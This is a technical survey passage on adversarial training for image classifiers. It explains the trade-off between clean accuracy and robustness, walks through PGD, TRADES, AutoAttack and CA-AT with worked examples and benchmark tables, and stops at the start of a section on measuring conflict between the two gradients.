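# Conflict-aware adversarial training: clean accuracy and adversarial robustness as competing training objectives

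## Adversarial training and its two objectives

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to classify an input correctly even after an attacker has altered it slightly. At every step, the training program finds small changes to the training images that would make the current network perform much worse, then adjusts the network to classify the altered images correctly. Few other defences have held up as well against determined attackers, but on most image tasks, a network trained this way makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs than a normally trained one.

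Conflict-aware methods treat the drop in clean accuracy as the result of a conflict between two training signals, one from ordinary inputs and one from altered ones. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method called CA-AT, which turns one signal towards the other before each update. Other methods change how much individual images count, or send the two signals through different parts of the network. All of them modify the same basic adversarial training procedure.

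### The classifier, its loss and the attacker's budget

The classifier is a network that takes an image $x$, stored as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns one score (a logit) for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label $y$. This loss is near zero when that probability is near 1 and grows without limit as it approaches 0.

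The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ depends on the network's weights $\theta$, often millions of numbers. Its gradient with respect to them, $\nabla_\theta L$, records how fast the loss would rise if each weight went up a little. A training step averages this gradient over a small batch of images, commonly 128, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L$$

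where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The loss also has a gradient with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$, and this is what an attacker uses. Training holds the image fixed and moves the weights downhill; an attack holds the weights fixed and moves the image uphill.

An adversarial example is an input $x + \delta$ that the network misclassifies even though the perturbation $\delta$ stays within a budget $\varepsilon$. Under an L-infinity budget, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. An L2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. The usual L-infinity budget for small colour images is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0–255 brightness scale. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under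 a particular attack and budget, and the figure is hard to interpret unless both are stated.

### Finding the perturbation

The cheapest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, approximated the loss around $x$ by a straight line. Under an L-infinity budget, the best move on a straight line is to push every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

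$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It is effective because it changes many pixels at once. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and an average weight magnitude of $m$, the score shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, so pixel changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score.

Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps. (The name is standard although the attack climbs the loss.) It begins at a random point inside the budget and then repeats

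$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns any point that has left the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. For an L-infinity budget that just means clipping each pixel's change to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. For an L2 budget it means shrinking the perturbation to length $\varepsilon$ if it has grown longer, and the step then follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, instead of its sign. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1.

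A toy classifier with two inputs illustrates the steps. Its score is $s = 2x_1 - x_2$, and it predicts class +1 when the score is positive and class −1 when it is negative. The input (0.50, 0.30) has true class +1, so the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-s})$. The perturbation budget is 0.25 in the L-infinity norm, and the step size is 0.2.

| Stage | Input | Perturbation | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
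| Unperturbed | (0.50, 0.30) | (0, 0) | 0.70 | 0.403 |
| Random start | (0.60, 0.20) | (0.10, −0.10) | 1.00 | 0.313 |
| After step 1 | (0.40, 0.40) | (−0.10, 0.10) | 0.40 | 0.513 |
| Step 2, before projection | (0.20, 0.60) | (−0.30, 0.30) | −0.20 | 0.798 |
| Step 2, after projection | (0.25, 0.55) | (−0.25, 0.25) | −0.05 | 0.718 |

The random start lands at a safer point than the original input. The input gradient there is (−0.54, 0.27), with signs (−1, +1), so the first step lowers $x_1$ by 0.2 and raises $x_2$ by 0.2. The second step repeats the move and exceeds the perturbation budget. Projection moves the point back to the edge of the budget, but the score is still negative and the classifier is now wrong.

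FGSM would have reached the same point in one step of 0.25, because in a linear model the gradient has the same signs everywhere. The outcome also depends on the choice of budget. With an L2 budget of 0.25, an attacker could lower this score by at most 0.25 × √5, about 0.56, which would leave it at 0.14 and the prediction correct.

In a deep network, the signs of the gradient change from point to point, so a single large step can miss adversarial examples that several small steps find. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that when the perturbation budget was large, networks trained on FGSM examples overfitted to those examples and had no robustness against PGD. When they ran PGD on single images from 100,000 random starting points each, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured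 that an attacker relying only on gradients would not do much better than PGD, which has held up only moderately well.

### Two goals in one number

Training needs a single number to minimise, and the simplest choice is the loss on the perturbed images alone. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

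The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice, PGD-AT runs PGD on each image, freezes the perturbation it finds, and takes an ordinary training step on the result. Danskin's theorem justifies the freezing for smooth functions, because the gradient at the worst perturbation is then a descent direction for the worst-case loss. Networks are not quite smooth and PGD finds the maximum only approximately, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss still fell steadily. The objective remains standard, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) starts from the same formula. The method needs much more computation than ordinary training, because ten attack steps add ten forward and backward passes through the network to every update.

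The PGD-AT objective has no separate term for clean accuracy and affects it only indirectly. A perturbation of zero is always within the budget, so the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the clean loss, and training lowers that bound. The objective provides no way to specify how much clean accuracy to give up for a point of robustness.

The weighted-average loss does. Write $L_c$ for the clean loss, on the unperturbed image, and $L_a$ for the adversarial loss, on the perturbed one. Their gradients with respect to the weights are the clean gradient $g_c$ and the adversarial gradient $g_a$. Training then minimises

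$$\lambda L_a + (1-\lambda) L_c$$

and each step follows $\lambda g_a + (1-\lambda) g_c$, with $\lambda$ fixed in advance. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives PGD-AT and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training. Xue and colleagues call this scheme Vanilla AT and use it as the baseline for CA-AT. (Their paper swaps two symbols, writing $\varepsilon$ for the perturbation and $\delta$ for the budget.)

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the two losses equal weight when they introduced FGSM. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The clean error did not rise, and in one network it fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, so the trade-off does not hold for every task.

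For the toy classifier, the clean gradient with respect to the two weights is (−0.17, −0.10) at the unperturbed input, and the adversarial gradient is (−0.13, −0.28) at the perturbed input. The cosine of the angle between them is 0.82, so they mostly agree. A descent step using the adversarial gradient, with a learning rate of 0.5, changes the weights from (2, −1) to about (2.06, −0.86). The clean score rises from 0.70 to 0.77, and the worst score an attacker can force rises from −0.05 to 0.04, which makes the input robust. With the same learning rate, a step using the clean gradient raises the clean score to 0.76 but leaves the worst score slightly below zero. Both gradients help both objectives in this example, but problems arise when they don't.

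Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the problem differently. An input counts towards the robust error if some permitted perturbation, including none at all, makes the network wrong. Such inputs fall into two groups: those the network already gets wrong, and those it gets right although the decision boundary lies within reach of the attacker. So robust error equals clean error plus what the paper calls boundary error. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

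$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x),\, p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities for $x$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two such lists differ and is zero when they match. Zhang and colleagues wrote the coefficient as $1/\lambda$. The now-common form with $\beta$ and a KL term appears in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020).

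Only the first term of the TRADES loss uses the correct label. The second term compares the network's predictions on the clean and adversarial images, so it is zero if the network gives the same wrong output probabilities for both. TRADES starts each attack from the image plus a tiny amount of random noise. Without this noise, the two predictions would be identical and their divergence would be at its minimum, where the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to follow.

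### Datasets, networks and the first measurements

Most of this research uses the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets, each with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 × 32 pixels. CIFAR-100 is much harder because it has 100 classes instead of 10, and so only a tenth as many training images per class.

Most of the networks are either ResNet-18 or wide residual networks. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced residual networks, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. ResNet-18 is an 18-layer version. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) introduced a shallower, wider design. In its notation, WRN-28-4 has 28 convolutional layers and four times the original width. With ordinary training, the paper's WRN-28-10 misclassified 4.17% of the CIFAR-10 test images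 and 20.50% of the CIFAR-100 test images.

Training for robustness lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide network on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3% with PGD-AT. The PGD-AT network had 45.8% accuracy under PGD with 20 steps (PGD-20) at a budget of 8/255.

Zhang and colleagues measured the tradeoff in more detail by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different TRADES coefficients. At 0.1, the network scored 91.31% on clean images and 26.53% under a 20-step PGD attack. At 1 it scored 87.01% and 44.68%, and at 5 it scored 81.72% and 50.64%. The tradeoff worsened as the coefficient rose: going from 0.1 to 1 added 18 points of robust accuracy and lost 4 points of clean accuracy, while going from 1 to 5 added only 6 points and lost 5. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the same range of coefficients, probably because the task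 is easier, as the researchers suggest.

### Why AutoAttack gives lower figures than PGD

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper estimate, because the attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. A weak attack misses more of them, so it overestimates robustness more. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of the failures of projected gradient descent (PGD) to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss it maximizes.

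The less obvious problem is with the loss. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes none of its predictions, but it can make the probability of the correct class round to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. This is one form of gradient masking, where a network looks robust only because gradient-based attacks fail on it.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks:

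- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and halves them when progress stalls, resuming each time from the best point so far.
- APGD-T uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. This divides the gap between the correct class and a chosen wrong class by another gap between scores, so that rescaling the scores changes nothing. It tries nine wrong classes in turn.
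- FAB-T looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, again for nine target classes.
- Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes, with up to 5,000 queries to the network, and keeps those that help.

The gradient-based attacks run for 100 steps each, without tuning for the network under test. An input counts as robust only if it withstands all four attacks. That rule alone lowers robust accuracy, since different attacks succeed on different images. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the four attacks individually left robust accuracies of 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10%, and together they left 44.04%. The published PGD figure was 47.04%. For TRADES, robust accuracy fell from the published 56.43% to 53.08%.

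Those corrections are modest, and the old conjecture about PGD was roughly right for these two networks. It failed badly for others. Across 49 networks from recent papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one, and the gap exceeded 10 points for 13. For the exception, the published figure was 0.03 points below AutoAttack's because the team had run a variant of plain PGD, which is not among AutoAttack's four attacks, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not a definitive one.

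### Current baseline figures

Results from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on training length, network size and attack settings. In *ExGrad*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran PGD-AT and TRADES under the same settings, as baselines for a method that can subtract part of the clean gradient from the update. They trained every network for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) with ten-step PGD, attacked it at a budget of 8/255, and repeated each run with three random seeds. The table gives mean accuracies in per cent, with the standard deviation across seeds.

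| Training | Network and dataset | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | WRN-28-4 on CIFAR-10 | 83.00 ± 0.47 | 53.41 ± 0.28 | 49.12 ± 0.21 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | WRN-28-4 on CIFAR-10 | 84.94 ± 1.84 | 50.23 ± 0.39 | 47.51 ± 0.33 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | WRN-28-4 on CIFAR-10 | 84.21 ± 0.67 | 52.33 ± 0.38 | 49.53 ± 0.05 |
| TRADES, β = 9 | WRN-28-4 on CIFAR-10 | 82.40 ± 0.30 | 53.12 ± 0.23 | 49.88 ± 0.16 |
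| PGD-AT | WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 | 85.74 ± 0.71 | 55.21 ± 0.38 | 51.84 ± 0.33 |
| PGD-AT | WRN-28-4 on CIFAR-100 | 53.69 ± 1.37 | 28.82 ± 0.26 | 24.42 ± 0.29 |

Raising β from 3 to 9 lowers clean accuracy by about 2.5 points and raises robust accuracy by 2.9 points under PGD-20, or 2.4 under AutoAttack. The robust gains are well above the noise. The clean figures are less reliable, because clean accuracy at β = 3 varies so much between seeds that its apparent advantage over β = 6 could easily be chance.

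The ranking of methods depends on the attack. PGD-AT has the highest PGD-20 accuracy of the four WRN-28-4 rows on CIFAR-10, but under AutoAttack it falls behind TRADES at both β = 6 and β = 9. Most of the drop comes from APGD-T, which alone lowers PGD-AT's accuracy from 53.41% to 49.15%, almost the full AutoAttack result. APGD-CE, which uses the same loss as PGD with a better search, lowers it only to 52.69%. A gain under PGD that does not appear under AutoAttack may therefore reflect the loss the attack uses more than the strength of the network.

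Under the TRADES decomposition, the PGD-AT network has a clean error of 17.00% and a boundary error of at least 33.88%. This means that it classifies roughly a third of all test images correctly but can be made to misclassify them by an attack. A bigger network reduces both errors, as the WRN-34-10 row shows. For ResNet-18, *GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the same group's other paper, reports a comparable baseline of 51.70% accuracy under PGD-20 for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

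The figures from the *ExGrad* reruns are all slightly inflated because, for each run, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on the test set and then reported results on that same set. They did this for every method, so comparisons within the table are less affected than comparisons with papers that select checkpoints differently. On WRN-28-4 and CIFAR-10, TRADES at β = 6 has higher mean clean accuracy and higher mean AutoAttack accuracy than PGD-AT, with only the loss changed, so a new method that claims a better trade-off has to beat more than PGD-AT.

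## Why clean accuracy and robustness pull apart

Researchers disagree about why training for robustness lowers clean accuracy, and the cause determines how much of the loss a better training method could recover. If the two goals are incompatible on the images being classified, no method can recover all of it. If the cause is too few training images, or the way networks learn from them, a network with both high clean accuracy and high robustness may exist, and researchers need a training method that finds it.

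### A task where no classifier has both

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task in which the trade-off is unavoidable. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature usually equals the label, and $d$ others are almost pure noise, with a mean that leans very slightly towards it:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu y,\, 1)$$

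With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\mu = 0.03$, the first feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. A single weak feature is right 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

An L-infinity budget of 0.06, which is twice $\mu$, is far too small for an attacker to change the sign of the first feature. But the attacker can shift every weak feature by $-0.06y$, which moves its mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$ and makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class.

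| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the first feature | 95% | 95% |
| Sign of the average weak feature | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Most accurate combination on clean data | 99.95% | 0.6% |

A cleverer combination doesn't help. Let $A$ be a classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose first feature is right, and $B$ its error rate on clean inputs whose first feature is wrong. After the shift, an input with a correct first feature has weak features from the opposite class. It is statistically identical to a clean input of that opposite class whose first feature is wrong. The classifier mislabels such clean inputs a fraction $B$ of the time, and only then does it label the attacked input correctly. The same argument gives $A$ for attacked inputs whose first feature is wrong. So if $e$ is the clean error,

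$$e = pA + (1-p)B, \qquad \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; pB + (1-p)A \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

where the last step uses $p \ge 0.5$. With $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% has at most 19%. Above 95%, every further point of clean accuracy lowers the ceiling on robust accuracy by 19 points.

The conflict comes from inputs on which the first feature and the weak features disagree. The weak features almost always indicate the correct label for these inputs on clean data, while the first feature usually does on attacked data, so the same input needs opposite labels in the two cases. More training data would not help, because the bound applies even when the distribution is known exactly. The training method does not cause the conflict either. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for slightly larger $\mu$, a linear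 classifier trained on the adversarial loss uses only the first feature and has accuracy $p$ on both clean and attacked inputs, while the same classifier trained on the clean loss scores above 99% on clean inputs and below 1% under attack.

They also trained networks on batches that were half clean and half adversarial, which amounts to weighted-average training with $\lambda = 0.5$. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, this gave 84.72% clean accuracy and 37.56% robust accuracy, compared with 79.57% and 41.93% for training on adversarial examples alone, so the gain in clean accuracy roughly equaled the loss in robust accuracy. On MNIST at a small budget, the half-and-half network was slightly better on both measures, so the trade-off depends on the task.

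### Non-robust features in real images

Whether photographs resemble this toy task is an empirical question, and Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tried to answer it. They define a feature as any function $f$ from an image to a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation stays positive after the worst permitted perturbation of each image:

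$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A useful non-robust feature is positively correlated with the label on clean data, but its worst-case correlation under attack is negative. In the toy task, an attack lowers the first feature's correlation from 0.90 to 0.84 and each weak feature's from 0.03 to −0.03. Training on the clean loss does not favor robust features over non-robust ones.

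To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 image slightly until a normally trained network assigned it to a chosen target class, then relabelled it as that class. For example, an image of a dog with an invisible perturbation towards "cat" was labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

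With randomly chosen targets, the new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data. A little of this accuracy could have come from robust features, because the perturbation can also slightly strengthen those of the target class. A second version ruled this out by assigning targets according to a fixed rule, so that all dogs became cats, for example. Every visible feature then pointed to the wrong class, and a network that relied on them would do worse than chance on the test set, but the network trained on this version still scored 43.7%.

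The reverse experiment started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded as it did to a given training image. A set of images made this way keeps mainly the features that the robust network uses. A network trained normally on this set, without adversarial attacks, had good clean accuracy and substantial robustness.

This is strong evidence that normally trained networks use patterns that an attacker can reverse, but weaker evidence that giving up those patterns must reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues point out that in some very similar settings a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training fails to find it. They also accept that some adversarial examples do not exploit useful features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) goes further, disputing whether the non-robust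 patterns should count as useful features. The account nevertheless remains standard. Wang and colleagues still use the toy task and these experiments to explain the trade-off in their 2026 work on sparse fine-tuning.

### Too few training images

Clean accuracy can fall even when a perfect classifier exists. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, by Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, shows this with a linear model that has three weights and noise-free data. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 2) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with target 2. Many weight vectors fit this input, and the learner chooses the one with the smallest norm, (0, 0, 2). Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct target, 1, as a stand-in for a perturbed example changes the smallest-norm fit to (0.5, 0.5, 2). This moves the first weight closer to its true value of 1, but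 it also moves the second weight away from 0, which was correct.

The extra example's effect on the test error depends on how much the inputs vary in each direction. With variances $v_1$ and $v_2$ along the first two axes, the expected squared error is $v_1$ before the extra example and $(v_1+v_2)/4$ after it. If $v_1 = 1$ and $v_2 = 10$, the error rises from 1 to 2.75, even though the added example was correct. One more example, say (1, −1, 0), would determine both weights and bring the error to zero. This trade-off disappears with enough data, unlike the one in the toy task of Tsipras and colleagues.

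On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between PGD-AT and ordinary training shrank as the labelled training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite. They found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were few images, especially on MNIST, and reduced it only as they added more. Both observations may be right. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues (2020) that, in some simple models with a weak attacker, the gap first widens with more data and then closes. The gap never closes when the attacker is strong enough to change the true answer.

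Labels are expensive, so Raghunathan and colleagues used robust self-training, which other groups had introduced to improve robustness. A normally trained network labels a large pool of unlabelled images, and a second network trains on these and the original labelled images with a clean loss and a robust loss. They proved that this never raises the clean error for noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data. On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 unlabelled images raised PGD-AT's clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 45.8% to 58.5%. For TRADES, clean accuracy rose from 84.0% to 89.7% and accuracy under the same attack rose from 55.4% to 63.1%.

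The same unlabelled images also raised the clean accuracy of ordinary training, from 95.2% to 96.4%. PGD-AT was still less accurate on clean images, but the gap narrowed from 7.9 points to 4.6.

### The best results so far

Later work replaced unlabelled photographs with far more images from generative models. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists the results for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The robust accuracies below come from AutoAttack, or from a stronger attack where one has found more errors.

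| Network | Generated images added | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 1 million | 83.53% | 56.66% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The three networks trained with one million added images come from the same work, so comparing them isolates the effect of network size fairly well. The largest scores about 5 points higher than the smallest in clean accuracy and 7.5 points higher in robust accuracy. The effect of added data is harder to isolate because the training recipes also changed. But with the same WRN-70-16 architecture, clean accuracy was 8 points higher and robust accuracy 13.5 points higher with 50 million added images than with none.

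The result in the last row, from 2024, was still the record in April 2026. A variant that modifies the network after training reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack cuts that to 73.10%. Robustness is much further from solved on CIFAR-100, where the top model on RobustBench has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy, even with 50 million generated images.

*VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust networks with normally trained ones of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust ones were substantially less accurate on clean images. Its best normally trained reference for CIFAR-10 scores 99.44%, nearly 6 points above the CIFAR-10 record holder. The gap looks much smaller on the leaderboard, where the normally trained reference scores 94.78%, but that reference is a much smaller network trained without extra images. Some robust networks match their reference in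 only one *VanillaBench* setting, CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5.

More scale is unlikely to close the gap. The record comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who trained wide residual networks of 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images. They then fitted a formula for the loss. With perfect generated images it reduces to

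$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training images, and $A$, $B$, $E$, $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink with scale, but $E$ does not. Converted into accuracy, the fit levels off near 90% robust accuracy. Getting close to that would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over $10^{21}$ for the record network. An extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude, from one training recipe, is not worth much as a precise figure.

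In their small study, human volunteers also scored only about 90% on the images that AutoAttack had produced against the record network, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer fitted their original labels. One perturbed horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse. Some of the missing robust accuracy is therefore an artefact of the benchmark, which counts a network's answer on such images as wrong even when it matches what people see. The result also weakens the common argument that the trade-off can't be inherent because humans are both accurate and robust. At 8/255, humans are not perfectly robust either, at least against perturbations designed for a robust network.

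### Are the classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that current training methods cause the tradeoff between clean accuracy and robustness. They measured the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. Their datasets included two that were new to this comparison, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (some ImageNet classes grouped into a few broad ones).

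| Dataset | Smallest distance from test to training set | Smallest distance within the training set | Twice the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.010 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.2 |

A handful of duplicated or very noisy images were first removed from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. All the distances exceed twice the perturbation budget, so the permitted regions around the two images in each pair cannot overlap.

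Yang and colleagues proved that such separation is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. Suppose images from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, and a classifier assigns each input to the class of its nearest image. An image perturbed by at most $r$ stays within $r$ of its own class and, by the triangle inequality, at least $r$ from every other class, so the prediction doesn't change (apart from exact ties). For CIFAR-10, a perturbed image stays within 0.031 of its own class and at least 0.18 from the others.

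The classifier in the proof measures distances to every possible image in a class, and no dataset contains them all. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples rather than whole distributions, and that their result does not guarantee perfect accuracy on new images. They still consider it good evidence because the test images were also far from training images of other classes.

The toy task shows why that inference is shaky. In a sample of 50,000 examples from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, with the numbers used above, the closest pair from opposite classes will almost certainly be more than 4 apart. That is over 60 times the budget of 0.06, yet no classifier for that task has both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. The L-infinity distance between two examples is their largest difference in any single feature, and with 10,000 noisy features, any two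 examples differ a lot in at least one. Photographs also have thousands of pixel values. Yang and colleagues are right that the toy distribution itself is not separated, since its bell curves overlap, but their measurement doesn't show whether the distribution behind CIFAR-10 is separated.

On CIFAR-10, their PGD-AT network correctly classified 99.84% of the clean training images and about 93% of the attacked ones. On test images, it got 83.51% of the clean ones and 43.51% of the attacked ones right. So the network had almost no trade-off on the images it learned from, but it lost both clean and robust accuracy on new ones.

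Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, recovered some of this loss. On SVHN, it raised PGD-AT's accuracy from 91.68% to 93.05% on clean images and from 54.17% to 57.90% under ten-step PGD. On CIFAR-10, it improved both measures for TRADES, but for PGD-AT it raised clean accuracy and slightly reduced robustness. Yang and colleagues attribute these gaps to the training methods. A shortage of data would explain them equally well, since more images and better regularisation both reduce overfitting.

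Other researchers blame the practice of training one set of weights on both goals at once. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains separate clean and adversarial copies of a network and periodically merges them. Wang, Ding and Wang found that in a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, 5% of the weights carried 67.7% of the total adversarial gradient magnitude. Setting those weights to zero cut accuracy under PGD-20 from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% cut it only to 39.48%. They conclude that robustness depends on a small subset of weights. But zeroing those same weights also cut clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%, so both goals depend heavily on them, and a training method cannot simply assign separate weights to each goal.

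### What a new update rule could achieve

Methods such as CA-AT change how the clean and adversarial gradients are combined, without changing the images or the network architecture. If the data force a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, such a method can help a network reach the best available trade-off or shift the balance between the two, but it can't improve both beyond that limit. In the toy task, the two losses are lowered by opposite answers on inputs where the features disagree, so any way of combining the gradients has to favour one loss. Under such a trade-off, once training is working well, any gain in clean accuracy should reduce robustness, and choosing a different fixed $\lambda$ should work about as well as using a more sophisticated rule.

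A shortage of data would leave more room for a new training rule to improve the trade-off, but it would also make the gradients a less reliable guide. The gradients are computed on training images, which a network can eventually fit almost perfectly under both losses, so a conflict between the gradients need not match the trade-off on test images. A new rule could still help by leading training to a different one of the many solutions that fit the training data, just as preferring a different weight vector would have changed the result in the regression example. If a method works this way, its advantage should shrink as generated images are added to the training set.

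If current training methods cause the trade-off, a new training rule could raise both clean and robust accuracy without extra data, and the gains should hold under AutoAttack. Changes to the loss have already achieved something like this. On RobustBench, the WRN-34-10 trained with TRADES has 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy. A 2024 network with the same architecture, trained with a modified divergence loss and no extra images, has 85.31% and 57.09%.

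The evidence suggests that a shortage of data is the largest cause at the usual CIFAR-10 settings, because added images are associated with larger gains in both clean accuracy and robustness than new losses are. The penalty that remains at the largest scale may be inherent in the task, though nobody has established how much of it is. Small networks trained on 50,000 images are far below the best known results on both measures, so a better update could improve both without contradicting any of these explanations. The improvement can be attributed to resolving the conflict only if the method beats a full range of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ values under AutoAttack, and also ordinary regularisers such as dropout.

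## Measuring the conflict between the two gradients

Whether the clean gradient $g_c$ and the adversarial gradient $g_a$ conflict, and so whether there is a conflict for a new update rule to resolve, depends on how researchers measure it. They use four measures, all of which compare the two gradients at one set of weights, usually on one batch of images. These measures can rank the same pairs of gradients in opposite orders.

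### Four measures

The simplest is the sign of the inner product. If a training step follows the adversarial gradient with a small learning rate $\eta$, the clean loss changes by about

$$\Delta L_c \approx -\eta\; g_c \cdot g_a$$

A training step on the adversarial images also lowers the clean loss when the inner product of the two gradients is positive, and raises it when the inner product is negative. The negative case is usually called gradient conflict. This definition comes from multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) treats two gradients as conflicting when their cosine similarity is negative.

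The cosine of the angle between the two gradients is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the gradients' directions agree, regardless of their lengths.

A third measure is the share of weights for which the two gradients have opposite signs. It counts a negligible entry as much as a large one. Two unrelated gradients disagree in sign on about half the weights, so a share of 40% indicates slight agreement.

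Xue and colleagues introduced a fourth measure for CA-AT:

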